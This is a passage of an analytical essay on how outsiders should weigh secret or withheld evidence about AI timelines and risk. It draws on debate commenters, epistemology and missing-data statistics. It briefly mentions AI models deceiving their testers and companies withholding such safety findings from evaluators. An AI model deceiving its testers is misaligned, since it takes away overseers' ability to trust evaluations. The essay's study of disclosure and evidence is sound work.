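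In Vaniver's example, Alice won't discuss biological weapons in public because terrorists might take up the idea. Someone who thinks her fears are overblown writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. If Alice knows an easy method, she could refute this in a sentence, but that sentence would tell people how to kill thousands. She would rather let the public go on believing something false, so readers see an argument that nobody has answered.

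The same could happen with AI. Suppose somebody expects powerful AI soon because technologies X and Y would work well together. Publishing that reason makes it more likely that somebody will combine them. A sceptic who says that progress will stall takes no such risk. Now suppose each side has ten equally good arguments, but six of those for short timelines go unpublished because they would help people build AI. The public hears four arguments for short timelines and ten against, so a fair-minded reader will wrongly side with the sceptics.

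Taylor answered that Alice could argue her case without publishing the method. She could use historical or hypothetical examples. She could also explain the method to Carol, whom both she and a doubter called Bob trusted, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous it was. If Alice refused to do any of this, Taylor was willing to let her reputation suffer, because it was possible but very unlikely that she was right. If she was wrong, Taylor thought the dynamics of a clique were a likelier explanation than selfishness.

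Vaniver asked whether enough Carols existed, since people often trust someone for private reasons, such as a good conversation. Taylor replied that only Alice and Bob need to trust Carol. That works when Bob is one person, but it is harder when he stands for the general public. METR now does roughly Carol's job for some AI companies, but even METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its assessment of Anthropic.

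Another commenter, who had no connection with any AI safety organisation, thought Taylor's standard was unfair to Alice. If she is honest and right, she has to reveal something dangerous or lose her reputation for knowing it, and the pressure to justify herself may affect what she chooses to study. This is a good reason not to call Alice a liar, but it gives us little reason to believe her, because she would behave the same way if she were mistaken.

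The example also assumes that Alice's method works, while real people in her position only believe that theirs do. If public criticism would have refuted four of the six hidden arguments for short timelines, readers are missing only two good arguments. Sceptics are missing some of their rebuttals too, since companies often keep failed approaches secret.

Alice's predicament is real, and it skews the public debate about timing. But how much it skews the debate depends on how many of the hidden rebuttals are sound, which the example doesn't show.

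### Reasons nobody has checked

Vaniver admitted that secrecy can leave mistakes uncorrected. People may already have tried to combine X with Y and found that it doesn't work, and somebody who never mentions the idea won't hear about it. Private discussion catches some of these mistakes, and Vaniver didn't think it obvious that public discussion would catch many more.

One commenter thought the lack of good public discussion of timelines made safety researchers more likely to be wrong and to spend their time on less relevant work. They also wasted effort rederiving each other's arguments and working out whom to trust, the commenter said, found it harder to coordinate, and looked less credible to other AI researchers. Most of these problems harm the field without affecting whether the withheld reasoning is correct, but the higher risk of error does affect it. The commenter was sceptical of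 any reasoning that nobody had written down and exposed to criticism, and doubted that safety researchers were better than thoughtful machine-learning researchers at predicting how AI would reach human level.

Financial incentives make the problem worse, because a company that seems close to powerful AI can attract investors. Another commenter thought universities and think tanks had an even stronger incentive to exaggerate, because talk of "great opportunities and great risks" helps them sell guidance. People who publish their arguments have the same incentives, but critics can at least find the mistakes in what they publish.

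People may also be too impressed by secrets. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy, including one in which people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. The researchers said in The New York Times that people tend to inflate the value of information simply because it is secret. The experiments weren't about AI, but an outsider imagining what a laboratory must know could easily make the same mistake, and so could a new employee who has just seen the confidential files.

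However, an article in War on the Rocks defends secrecy in intelligence work partly because advisers are more candid, and more likely to tell powerful people the truth, in private. An AI researcher might likewise admit privately that a celebrated method is disappointing, or that it works alarmingly well. But candour helps most when the people talking disagree. If they all expect powerful AI soon, they can be frank with one another without anyone raising the most important objection.

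The argument from funding also has limits. Alexander pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. An outsider who never relied on technology executives loses no evidence on learning that they are biased. Taylor agreed that the executives' bias wouldn't show that the opposite of what they said was true. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give someone's unsupported word less weight, which may barely change the outsider's view.

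Taylor accepted that some technical details should stay secret, but thought it was unwise to keep strategy secret, because people with bad strategic beliefs do stupid things and people who don't know each other's plans get scared. Vaniver replied that strategy implies details. A plan that prioritizes biosecurity, for example, implies that biology is more dangerous than some other sciences. Explaining why something is secret can be awkward for the same reason. Someone with five reasons for privacy may be able to share only three, and listeners may think they have heard them all.

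### The cost of publishing a mistake

The commenter who had listed the costs of secrecy also argued that the more likely the secret reasoning is to be wrong, the less harm sharing it would do, because a mistaken account of how to build powerful AI won't help anybody build it. Vaniver mostly agreed.

Suppose that publishing capability reasoning does 100 units of harm if the reasoning is sound and 10 units of good if it's mistaken, because somebody will correct it. (These numbers, like the others below, are invented.) Someone who is 90% confident in the reasoning expects 90 units of harm and only 1 of good, and should keep quiet. Someone who is 5% confident expects 5 units of harm and 9.5 of good, and should publish. The expected harm and good are equal when the probability that the reasoning is sound is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

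With these numbers, an organisation could sensibly keep an argument secret while thinking it 85% likely to be wrong. This is a problem for anyone who pleads secrecy with modest confidence, and a bigger one for outsiders who are impressed by the plea. Outsiders can't infer from careful secrecy that the organisation is sure of its argument, because it may only think that publication would be terrible if the argument turned out to be right.

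An exception is that a forecast can be wrong while the technical idea behind it is useful. Combining X and Y might make training models 20% cheaper without bringing powerful AI close. Publishing the argument would then help developers a little, even though its conclusion was false.

The commenter's historical comparison was recursive self-improvement. Two decades earlier, people could have worried that publishing the idea would encourage somebody to build self-improving AI, but the commenter thought publishing it had clearly been right. Perhaps it was, but a general idea helps a developer much less than "combine X with Y," so the comparison supports publishing general arguments more than it supports publishing methods.

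### Everyone feels silenced

Alexander has remarked that both sides of a dispute can feel uniquely silenced. So when one side complains that it can't speak freely, an outsider can't infer from the complaint which side has the better hidden arguments.

In the 2019 exchange, Alexander compared Taylor's post to an essay that called the Democratic Party a scam because its supporters had been influenced by their families and by campaign advertisements. Even if those influences were real, the essay would be a poor guide to which party was right unless it also covered the influences on Republicans. Alexander thought somebody could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards *long* timelines, in which case Taylor's essay had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and readers shouldn't update on it.

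Taylor didn't think an equally compelling essay was possible, at least not an honest one. Courts let a lawyer present only one side, and some cases turn out to be stronger than others. This is a fair defence of writing a one-sided essay, but it's less helpful to a reader who has heard only that side.

A commenter gave some of the other side's case, saying that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019 and that short ones sounded a little like hype. Researchers who had lived through an "AI winter," a period when excitement about AI collapsed and funding followed, were especially afraid of another. A professor might therefore have lost respect for predicting powerful AI within ten years, though the same prediction would have won a company executive new investors. Outsiders needed to correct for these incentives differently depending on whether they learned about AI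 mainly from professors or from executives.

Alexander is right that feeling silenced is weak evidence. Suppose people complain of being silenced 90% of the time when they are and 80% when they aren't. Their complaint has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. But it doesn't follow that the two sides are equally silenced, and it would be quite a coincidence if the pressures on them were exactly equal. Alexander suggested a survey asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. That would be much better evidence than either side's complaints, although it would measure people's reluctance to speak and not the quality of what they held back.

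### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

Someone who sympathises with Alice might say that her having reasons is itself a reason to believe her, even if they don't know what those reasons are. The philosopher Richard Feldman defended a principle of this sort in 2007: "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P."

Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, quote the passage in which Feldman introduced the principle while discussing a theist and an atheist who each have a private insight they can't communicate. Each knows about the other's insight, and Feldman saw no basis for either to prefer their own merely because it was theirs. So the principle was about private evidence on both sides from the start. An outsider who credits one laboratory's secret reasons for expecting AI soon should also credit another's secret reasons for expecting a delay.

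The principle that evidence of evidence is evidence has counterexamples. In *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, Fitelson (2011) imagines a card drawn at random from an ordinary pack. John knows which card it is, and we learn only that it's black. This raises the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If he knew that, he would have conclusive evidence that the card was an ace. But the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13.

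The inference fails because the news made one piece of evidence for an ace more likely but ruled out others, such as John's knowing that the card is the ace of hearts. Something similar can happen with AI secrets. Suppose a laboratory's secret is equally likely to be about chips or about software, and that one secret in ten of either kind would bring powerful AI close. Then we learn that the secret is about chips. The probability that the laboratory has a decisive secret about chips rises from 5% to 10%, but the probability that it has a decisive secret of either kind stays at 10%.

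Fitelson's other example is a man called Joe who has a full head of white hair. John knows Joe's age, and the white hair makes it more likely that John knows Joe is over 35. Being over 35 is some evidence that a man is bald, but Joe's full head of hair shows that he isn't.

Philosophers have tried to repair the principle that evidence of evidence is evidence. Roche (2014), in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, adds a condition from probability theory under which the principle holds. Applied to secret reasons, the condition is that once we know whether the secret evidence exists, the announcement of it must not count against the claim. Tal and Comesaña show that evidence of evidence can be evidence even when this condition is not met.

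Tal and Comesaña make two changes. They ask whether the news makes it more likely that good evidence exists, not just that a particular person has it. They also require that the news not defeat the evidence it reveals. Suppose a leaked memo describes a secret test in which an AI system appeared to do a month of research by itself, but adds that the system found the answers online. The memo is excellent evidence that an impressive result exists, but anyone who reads the whole memo should ignore that result.

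Feldman's principle therefore still holds for most AI secrets, in a modest form. An organisation's announcement that it has private reasons usually raises the probability that good reasons exist, so it usually counts as evidence. But the principle sets no minimum for that increase, and a likelihood ratio of 1.01 would satisfy it.

Outsiders also tend to infer secret evidence from people's behaviour, which is riskier. Vaniver gave the example of somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance that they have Lyme disease. They may reasonably go to a lot of trouble over it, because early treatment works much better than late treatment. Similarly, a group that spends nearly all its time preparing for powerful AI within ten years may think a later arrival is more likely, but focus on the early scenario because it is more urgent. An outsider who mistakes the group's activity for a forecast of early arrival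 will then imagine secret evidence to explain it.

### When to defer to an insider

An insider who has read everything an outsider has, and has also seen the secret material, seems to be in a strictly better position. Eder and Brössel argue in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence* that the outsider should then adopt the insider's probability, as long as the evidence is true and both would reason from it in the same way.

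Having more evidence doesn't make someone's conclusion reliable unless they also reason well about it. Patients usually have more evidence about their own injuries than their doctors do, since they know where it hurts and how they fell. Doctors ask for that evidence and reason about it themselves rather than adopt the patient's diagnosis, but an outsider can't do this when the argument is secret.

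The other difficulty is that insiders rarely have *all* of an outsider's evidence. A laboratory's staff know things about their own models, while an economist may know more about how slowly companies adopt new technology. Each has something the other lacks. Eder and Brössel show that in such cases the combined support depends on how strongly each body of evidence supports the claim and on how well the two fit together. In terms of likelihood ratios:

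combined ratio = your ratio × their ratio × adjustment for fit

If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it's false, the adjustment is 1 and the ratios multiply. If they are the same evidence, with a ratio of 3, the adjustment is 1/3 and the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3, because hearing your own evidence from somebody else doesn't make it stronger.

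The adjustment can also reduce the weight of the other person's evidence to zero. Eder and Brössel describe a detective, Melina, whose evidence points to a suspect called Lefty. A colleague working with the chief of police then reports that they have evidence against someone else, Righty. Melina knows that the chief is having a secret affair with Lefty. She doesn't change her mind, because Lefty's guilt would explain both her own evidence and why the chief's investigation found only evidence against Righty.

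An outsider is often in Melina's position when they learn that an AI company has private evidence that its own model is safe, or that a group funded to reduce AI risk has private evidence of danger. They only have to ask whether people with those interests would have found and kept that sort of evidence anyway. They don't have to think anybody is lying, since the evidence may all be true.

### Counting the same reasons twice

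Suppose an outsider and an insider both start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that powerful AI will arrive within ten years. The public arguments have a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises both to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The insider's secret reasons have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the insider's odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. The insider announces the 60% figure and says that some of the reasons for it are secret.

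An outsider who trusts the insider completely should move from 33% to 60% and no further, because the 60% already takes into account the insider's secret reasons for expecting AI soon. Treating those reasons as separate evidence and multiplying the odds by 3 again would give 9 to 2, or 82%, which is higher than the insider's own estimate.

A less obvious mistake is to count the public arguments twice. The insider's odds have moved from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. An outsider who treats that whole shift as new evidence multiplies their own odds of 1:2 by 6 and arrives at 75%. But they have already used the public arguments, which account for a factor of 2, so only the remaining factor of 3 is new to them.

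*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) discusses a related puzzle about people who notice that they have judged something to be true. A rational person's judgment seems to be evidence, but they would be double counting if they added it to the evidence that produced it. Weatherson compares this to a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints matter because they show that the suspect was there, so they add nothing once the detective knows that.

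When secret reasons become public, the outsider needs to make a similar allowance. Suppose the trusting outsider is at 60% when the insider publishes the reasons. If they turn out to be as good as promised, with a ratio of 3, the outsider should stay at 60%. If the ratio is only 1.5, the outsider should fall back to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. So a published argument can be a good argument for short timelines and still make a reader's timeline longer, if the reader expected a stronger argument.

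When an insider announces only a probability, outsiders have to guess how much of it comes from arguments they have already read. It would help if the insider also said what share of the reasons was secret.

### How soon and how dangerous

The 2019 exchange was only about *when* powerful AI would arrive, but the risk also depends on how dangerous that AI would be.

Suppose an outsider thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The outsider's estimate of the risk is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Suppose also that seeing secret capability reasoning would raise the first probability to 70%, and so raise the risk to 7%. If the outsider also learned of a secret safety advance that cut the second probability to 6%, the risk would be 0.7 × 0.06, or 4.2%, which is lower than the original 5%.

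With the first number at 0.7, the risk falls below the original 5% whenever the second number is below about 0.071. A safety advance that removed 30% of the danger would therefore outweigh a fairly dramatic secret about capabilities. An outsider who has heard only that a laboratory is hiding "reasons to think AI is close" can't tell whether it is also hiding such a safety advance.

It might be. MIRI's secrecy covered alignment research, so a policy meant partly to contain dangerous ideas could also have hidden reassuring ones.

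However, other developers can't use a secret safety advance. The 0.06 could arise if the advance cuts the danger from 10% to 2%, but only for the laboratory that has it, and there is a 50% chance that some other laboratory builds the system that matters. The average is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06. If everyone had the advance and used it, the risk would be 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%. So withheld progress on alignment makes the full case for risk weaker than the public one, but by much less than if the progress were shared.

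The capability secret may also matter less than the rise from 5% to 7% suggests, because those figures cover only the next ten years. Suppose powerful AI is certain to arrive eventually and is equally dangerous whenever it does. Then the risk over all time is 10%, and a secret that makes the arrival date earlier doesn't change it. If AI that arrives after those ten years would be safer, with a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, the secret raises the total risk from 7.5% to 8.5%. That increase depends entirely on the assumption that extra time makes AI safer. People who expect more time to bring only more powerful chips and more competitors could reasonably reject that assumption.

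Some capability reasoning does bear directly on danger, because it concerns what kind of AI is coming. A secret route to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow might raise the second number to 0.15 and the ten-year risk to 10.5%, while a route to systems that people can easily inspect would lower both. This is perhaps the best reason to care what Alice's secret is, and not just that she has one.

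### What has changed since 2019

When Taylor wrote, an outsider could look at the available AI systems and reasonably doubt that very powerful AI was near. The best-known language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, could produce a few plausible paragraphs before it went off topic. Anyone who expected powerful AI within ten years needed an argument about where the technology was going, and the good arguments might have been secret.

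Anyone who uses the products can now see that progress is rapid. Companies advertise what their models can do, and Anthropic has said publicly that AI is significantly speeding up Anthropic's research. An outsider no longer has to trust Alice about X and Y to think that powerful AI could arrive soon.

This reduces the value of secret arguments for short timelines. In the example above, the secret that raised the first number from 0.5 to 0.7 had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Suppose public progress has since raised the first number to 0.9, while the second is still 0.1, so the risk is 9%. Evidence of the same strength would now raise the first number only to about 0.95, and the risk to 9.5%.

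If a laboratory has secret evidence of the same strength (a ratio of about 2.3) that its unreleased models are dangerous, the second number rises from 0.1 to about 0.21, and the risk roughly doubles, to 18.5%. If the secret evidence is equally strong but reassuring, the risk falls to about 4%. Outsiders who are already fairly sure that powerful AI is coming can therefore learn much more from what companies know about how their unreleased models behave and whether the safeguards work than from another argument that progress will be fast.

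Secrets about timing are still valuable. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive within ten years may have no idea whether it will take two years or eight, and a government that has to prepare for it would want to know. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment concerned this sort of question.

But Alice's excuse doesn't easily apply to the newer kind of secret. Explaining why X and Y fit together means explaining how to build something, which usually isn't true of reporting that a model deceived its testers, and how often. A company may have good security reasons to withhold exactly how someone got around a safeguard, but it could normally say that someone had. When it doesn't, embarrassment and commercial interest are more likely explanations than they were for a small nonprofit with a theory about the future of AI.

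Taylor's proposal to find a Carol also works better now. In 2019 Carol would have had to judge a speculative argument, and she might have shared Alice's mistakes. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model can test it without relying on the company's reasoning. METR's fairly reassuring verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models needn't contradict the worried sources who spoke to reporters that autumn, since the sources were describing a trend and METR was assessing particular models.

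## Correcting for what is missing

An outsider who has decided whether the unpublished material probably strengthens or weakens the case for AI risk still has to decide how much to adjust their estimate. Statisticians have long faced the same problem with missing data in surveys, medical trials and scientific journals. The right correction depends on why the data are missing.

Data are *missing at random* if an item's chance of being absent doesn't depend on its content, once we account for what we can observe. They are *missing not at random* if the chance still depends on the content. The statistician Donald Rubin drew this distinction in 1976. In an income survey, older people may be more likely to skip the question about pay. If rich and poor people of the same age skip it equally often, the data are missing at random, and a researcher can fix the problem by giving extra weight to the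 older people who answered. If people skip the question because they are rich, the data are missing not at random, and weighting by age won't correct for their absence.

Suppose AI companies ran 80 safety tests, 40 on chatbots and 40 on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. (Numbers in this and later examples are invented unless they come from a named study.) The companies published 30 chatbot results, 3 of them alarming, and 10 agent results, 5 of them alarming, so 20% of the published results were alarming. If, within each group, what a result showed didn't affect whether it was published, then 10% of all the chatbot tests and 50% of all the agent tests were alarming. That makes 24 of the 80 tests, or 30%.

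But perhaps the companies were half as likely to publish an alarming agent result as a reassuring one. The 5 alarming results would then represent twice as many tests as the 5 reassuring ones. About 27 of the 40 agent tests would have been alarming, and the overall alarming share would be about 38%. The published results are identical in both cases, so outsiders can't tell which correction is right without knowing something about how the companies chose what to publish.

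Most of the filters on AI risk listed earlier depend on content, as non-disparagement clauses do, so the data are missing not at random. A few are closer to random and so easier to correct for, such as MIRI's secrecy, which covered harmless results as well as dangerous ones.

### Reweighting

The simplest correction gives each published item a weight. If people publish only half of the arguments of some kind, each published one stands for two:

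estimated total = number published ÷ share published

Suppose a reader counts 8 published arguments for some claim about AI risk and 4 against it. Here is what different filters would imply:

| Share published, for | Share published, against | Estimated total, for | Estimated total, against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 80% | 16 | 5 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 10 |

The reader's two-to-one majority grows to more than three to one under one filter and disappears under the other. Both filters are plausible, but a worried reader would probably choose the one that increases the majority, and a sceptical reader the one that removes it.

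The proportion of arguments on each side depends only on the ratio of the two publication rates. Here the sides become equal if an argument against the claim is half as likely to be published as an argument for it, whether the rates are 80% and 40% or 10% and 5%. It's hard to say what share of the arguments against the claim are published, but it may be possible to say whether they are published at less than half the rate of arguments for it.

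A count of arguments doesn't measure their strength. With the filter in the second row, 8 arguments for the claim are hidden. If people hid them because they were hazardous, and hazardous arguments are twice as strong as the rest, the full case for the claim is as strong as 24 ordinary arguments, not 16. If people hid them because they were half-finished, the full case may be barely stronger than the published 8.

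Low publication rates also make the method unstable. If people publish 5% of some kind of argument, each published one stands for 20, and a reader who happens to find one more will add 20 to the estimated total. If the rate is zero, reweighting can't work, because there is nothing to reweight. This is a serious problem for capability reasoning, since people who have a working recipe for powerful AI may never publish any part of it.

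### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious method from the late 1980s. The researcher works out the best and worst possible contents of the missing items, rather than guessing their actual contents.

Suppose a company has made 20 findings about a model and published 12, of which 3 are alarming. The share of all 20 that are alarming is 15% if the 8 unpublished findings are all reassuring and 55% if they are all alarming, so the true share must lie in that range, whatever the company's motives. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the findings are missing, and reading the published ones more carefully can't narrow it.

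Extra assumptions can narrow the range. An outsider might assume that the unpublished findings are, on average, at least as alarming as the published ones, a quarter of which are alarming. At least 2 of the 8 must then be alarming, and the range becomes 25% to 55%. If the outsider also assumes that the unpublished findings are at most twice as alarming as the published ones, no more than 4 of the 8 are alarming, and the range shrinks to 25% to 35%. Somebody who assumes instead that the company mostly hides working safeguards would get 15% to 25%. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. His method lets readers see which part of the conclusion comes from the data and which part comes from an assumption they may reject.

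Calculating bounds on the alarming share requires knowing how many findings are missing. If the company might have made anywhere from 20 to 60 findings, the alarming share could be as low as 3 in 60, or 5%, and as high as 51 in 60, or 85%. A company could therefore make outsiders much better informed by publishing the number of findings it made, even if it released none of the missing ones.

Nobody can supply such a count for arguments about AI risk in general, because people think of reasons in conversation and forget them, and they disagree about whether something is one argument or three. Without a count, the bounds run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The method works for a company's tests on a particular model, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the debate as a whole.

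### Selection models

Researchers use a *selection model* to try to estimate the process that determines which data they see. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known kind in the 1970s while studying women's wages. Researchers could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and women who could earn little were more likely to stay at home, so the average wage of working women was a poor estimate of what women in general could earn.

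Heckman's method estimates two equations together. One describes who works and the other describes what people would earn if they worked, and the model allows the unobserved causes of working and of earnings to be related. It's most convincing when the researcher has a variable that affects whether a woman works but not the wage she could get. The usual example is whether she has young children, although people dispute whether that has no effect on her wage.

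The equivalent for AI might be a new law that changed what companies publish without changing what they find. Suppose that 10% of published safety results were alarming while publication was voluntary, and 30% were alarming after a law forced companies to publish everything. The odds that a published result was alarming would have risen from 1:9 to 3:7. If the tests and models had stayed the same, companies must previously have been about a quarter as likely to publish an alarming result as a reassuring one. In practice, models change so quickly that an outsider could not be sure how much of the increase came from the law.

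The same approach can measure the filter on scientific papers. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) estimates how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. A result is *statistically significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. In the paper's running example, a journal is ten times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones. If a treatment had no effect, about 5% of studies of it would find a significant effect by chance, but they would make up about 34% of the studies of it in the journal.

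Their first method uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new people. If journals didn't filter by result, a significant original with an insignificant replication would be as common as the reverse. If there are instead 100 cases of the first kind and 10 of the second, journals must have been ten times as likely to publish a significant original as an insignificant one. The method requires researchers to report every replication, so it fails if replications appear only when they debunk the original.

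The second method compares many published studies of different sizes. If the true effects are similar and nobody filters the results, the estimates from small studies should vary more than those from large studies but have about the same average. If small studies with unimpressive results are oddly scarce, the pattern of missing results shows how researchers and journals selected what to publish.

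Andrews and Kasy estimate from replications that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies that found significant job losses were about 3 times as likely to be published as studies that found no significant effect. Research on deworming children seemed to have the opposite publication bias, favouring studies that found no significant effect on weight, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no bias at all. The size of the bias varies so much between subjects that the figure for psychology can't be applied to AI.

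Arguments about AI risk don't meet the requirements of either method. The argument that a capable AI system would resist being switched off and the argument that businesses will adopt AI slowly aren't measurements of the same quantity. Neither has a known margin of error, and researchers can't draw a new argument from the same population the way they can draw a new sample of volunteers.

Safety tests are more promising for this kind of correction. Independent evaluators could repeat 100 published company tests and report every result. If their results differed from the published ones mostly in one direction, that could show how companies select what to publish. The evaluators would need to test the same models, and no company could have the right to block their report. Even then, the estimate would cover only the kinds of test that companies sometimes publish.

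### Advice from philosophers

Philosophers have asked whether the mere likelihood of hidden evidence should make us less confident in a belief. Joshi argues that it should if people are under pressure not to share evidence against that belief.

In Joshi's example, three engineers look after a dam. They all know the same two good reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break: heavy rain, a faulty spillway or a badly maintained pipe. Local politicians are proud of the dam, so none of the engineers mentions their worry. Each counts two reasons against one and concludes that the dam will hold. If all the reasons are equally strong, the full evidence favors the dam breaking, by three reasons to two.

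Suppose an engineer who knows about the pressure thinks that each of her two colleagues has a 50% chance of hiding a worry like hers. There is then a 25% chance that neither is hiding one, which leaves her two-to-one majority intact, a 50% chance that one is, which makes a tie, and a 25% chance that both are, which reverses the majority. She should be about evenly balanced between the two conclusions, even though she has no new facts about the dam.

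The same thing could happen at an AI company if three people each know of a different weak safeguard and nobody wants to delay a launch. It could also happen in a group that works to reduce AI risk, if three researchers each doubt a different step of the usual argument and don't want to seem disloyal. By Joshi's reasoning, the company's staff should be less confident that the model is safe, and the researchers should be less confident that a catastrophe is likely.

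The two pressures could cancel out, but an outsider who listens to both groups without knowing which pressure is stronger still has reason to be less confident. Joshi illustrates this with a well-shaken jar of 100 marbles. If someone takes 10 from the top and gets 8 blue and 2 red, that is good evidence that most of the marbles are blue. The evidence is much weaker if the red marbles are heavier and tend to sink. If the red marbles also contain iron and a magnet above the jar pulls them up, the sample is fair only if the two forces are exactly equal.

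A reader who knows that pressures discourage publication on both sides of the AI risk debate, but not how strong they are, may have no reason to raise or lower an estimate of 20%. But the estimate seems less secure than it would be without those pressures, and the reader should expect new disclosures to change it more.

One objection to Joshi is that people are easily misled, so discouraging bad arguments could leave everyone better informed. Joshi accepts this where real experts have already examined and rejected the evidence, as with a small study that links a vaccine to autism. But experts can also be under pressure. Joshi imagines a dictatorship whose economists disappear if they report bad news. We should doubt their optimistic graphs even if every figure is accurate, but we can trust the country's weather forecasters as much as we normally would, because they face no such pressure.

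It is important to distinguish pressure against poor work from pressure against unwelcome conclusions. Joshi suggests being most suspicious on subjects in which a community is emotionally invested. AI risk is plainly one of these, both for people who have devoted their careers to preventing a catastrophe and for those who have devoted theirs to building the technology. Pressure can also stop people from looking for evidence, and disclosure cannot recover evidence that nobody gathered.

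Joshi doesn't say how much confidence to give up. He builds on the work of the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, whose general test is whether your evidence is a *fair sample* of all the evidence. A sample is fair if the process that brought it to you was equally likely to bring you any other set of the same size. If you have reason to doubt that your evidence is a fair sample, Ballantyne thinks you have reason to doubt your belief.

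Hardly anyone's evidence about AI would pass that test, and the philosopher Joe Milburn argues that we shouldn't want it to. Someone with time for 12 articles and 2 books on free will would learn much more from classics recommended by specialists who disagree with one another than from 14 works picked at random, most of which would be mediocre. A sample should support the same conclusion as the whole body of evidence. A random sample tends to match the proportions of the whole, but it will probably miss a single piece of evidence decisive enough to outweigh all the rest.

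Milburn's objection is also a reason not to rely too heavily on reweighting, which tries to recover the proportions of a fair sample. An outsider with limited time should look for the strongest argument on each side before estimating how many arguments there are.

Milburn also denies that lacking most of the evidence is a problem in itself. A philosopher who has never read a medical journal can be sure that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. It becomes a problem when you learn that competent people have evidence you haven't seen and think it justifies doubting your view. Milburn imagines a teenager, Pat, who became a convinced behaviourist after reading the psychologist B. F. Skinner. She then hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked behaviourism, but she doesn't know his arguments. She can't dismiss them on the grounds that behaviourism is true. She needs some independent reason, such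 as a reliable expert telling her that they fail.

People who have read Anthropic's redacted evidence are in Chomsky's position, except that they were unsure what it showed. This should trouble an outsider who is certain that AI is safe, or that it will kill everyone. But Milburn's argument is about beliefs people take for granted, so it gives much less reason to reconsider to someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 15%, since that estimate already allows for being wrong.

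Milburn also warns against correcting for the same missing evidence more than once. After you lower your confidence because you lack some evidence, you still lack it, so you might think you should lower your confidence again. If you kept doing this, you would end up believing nothing.

Many philosophers who think that unseen evidence matters rely on examples Gilbert Harman published in 1973. In one, someone reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, without knowing that everybody else has since heard false denials. Many people feel that the reader doesn't really *know* about the assassination. But Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman would still have called the reader's belief justified, so the examples don't directly support the stronger claim that unseen evidence can make a belief unjustified.

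Goldberg thinks Harman's middle position is unstable. Either evidence you don't have makes no difference to what you know in such cases, or it makes a difference by undermining your justification. The second option implies that justification depends partly on what other people are entitled to expect of you. For example, a doctor might be unjustified in recommending a treatment if there are studies against it that she ought to have read but didn't. Evidentialists, who think that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, reject this. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* argues that there is a better way to reach the right verdict about careless inquirers.

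If Goldberg's second option is correct, the same secret could matter more for some people than for others. Nobody expects an ordinary reader to have seen what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A regulator who can legally demand that material is more like the doctor, and would have a poor excuse for being confident without asking for it. An ordinary reader who has ignored METR's *published* findings has no better excuse for being confident.

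### A limit on perfect correction

*Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says that filtered evidence can be very misleading but is still useful if considered with care. In 2020 the MIRI researcher Abram Demski argued that perfect care is impossible, even for a reasoner with unlimited time and memory.

As in the coin example, a listener who wants to allow for filtering needs some theory of what the speaker says and when. Demski imagines a speaker who recites theorems of arithmetic to a listener who is sure that the speaker is honest. The argument runs as follows:

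1. A computer program can list, one after another, every theorem that follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. An open-minded listener gives at least some probability to the theory that the speaker is following this list.
2. Everything the speaker says fits the theory, so the listener's confidence in it eventually passes 50%.
3. The theory implies that the speaker will state every theorem sooner or later, and the listener is certain that whatever the speaker states is true. The listener must therefore already give every theorem a probability above 50%, including theorems nobody has mentioned yet.
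4. If the listener is consistent, every statement that the axioms disprove must get less than 50%. Anyone could then separate provable statements from disprovable ones by looking up the listener's probabilities. Logicians have shown that no computer program can do this for all of arithmetic.

So if a computer could calculate a listener's beliefs, that listener cannot simultaneously be consistent, trust the speaker completely and stay open to every theory of what the speaker might say. A listener who ignored the speaker's reasons and checked only the statements would not face this particular problem.

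A commenter thought the argument had little to do with filtering. In the commenter's view, the difficulty comes from trying to predict everything a speaker will ever say, and would arise whether or not the speaker was honest. Demski conceded that the result might be better presented as a limit on a certain kind of learning, and explained that he had found it while puzzling over filtered evidence. He still thought it was a problem for the standard theory of rational belief, which doesn't allow for accepting a theory now and discovering its implications later.

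The result rules out a perfect correction over every possible filter, but it still allows readers of AI companies' reports to make rough corrections over a few simple ones. Readers have to choose which filters to consider, and their answer will depend partly on that choice.

### How people actually correct

Most people correct for missing information far less well than logic allows. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people allow for missing information when they know exactly how the information was filtered.

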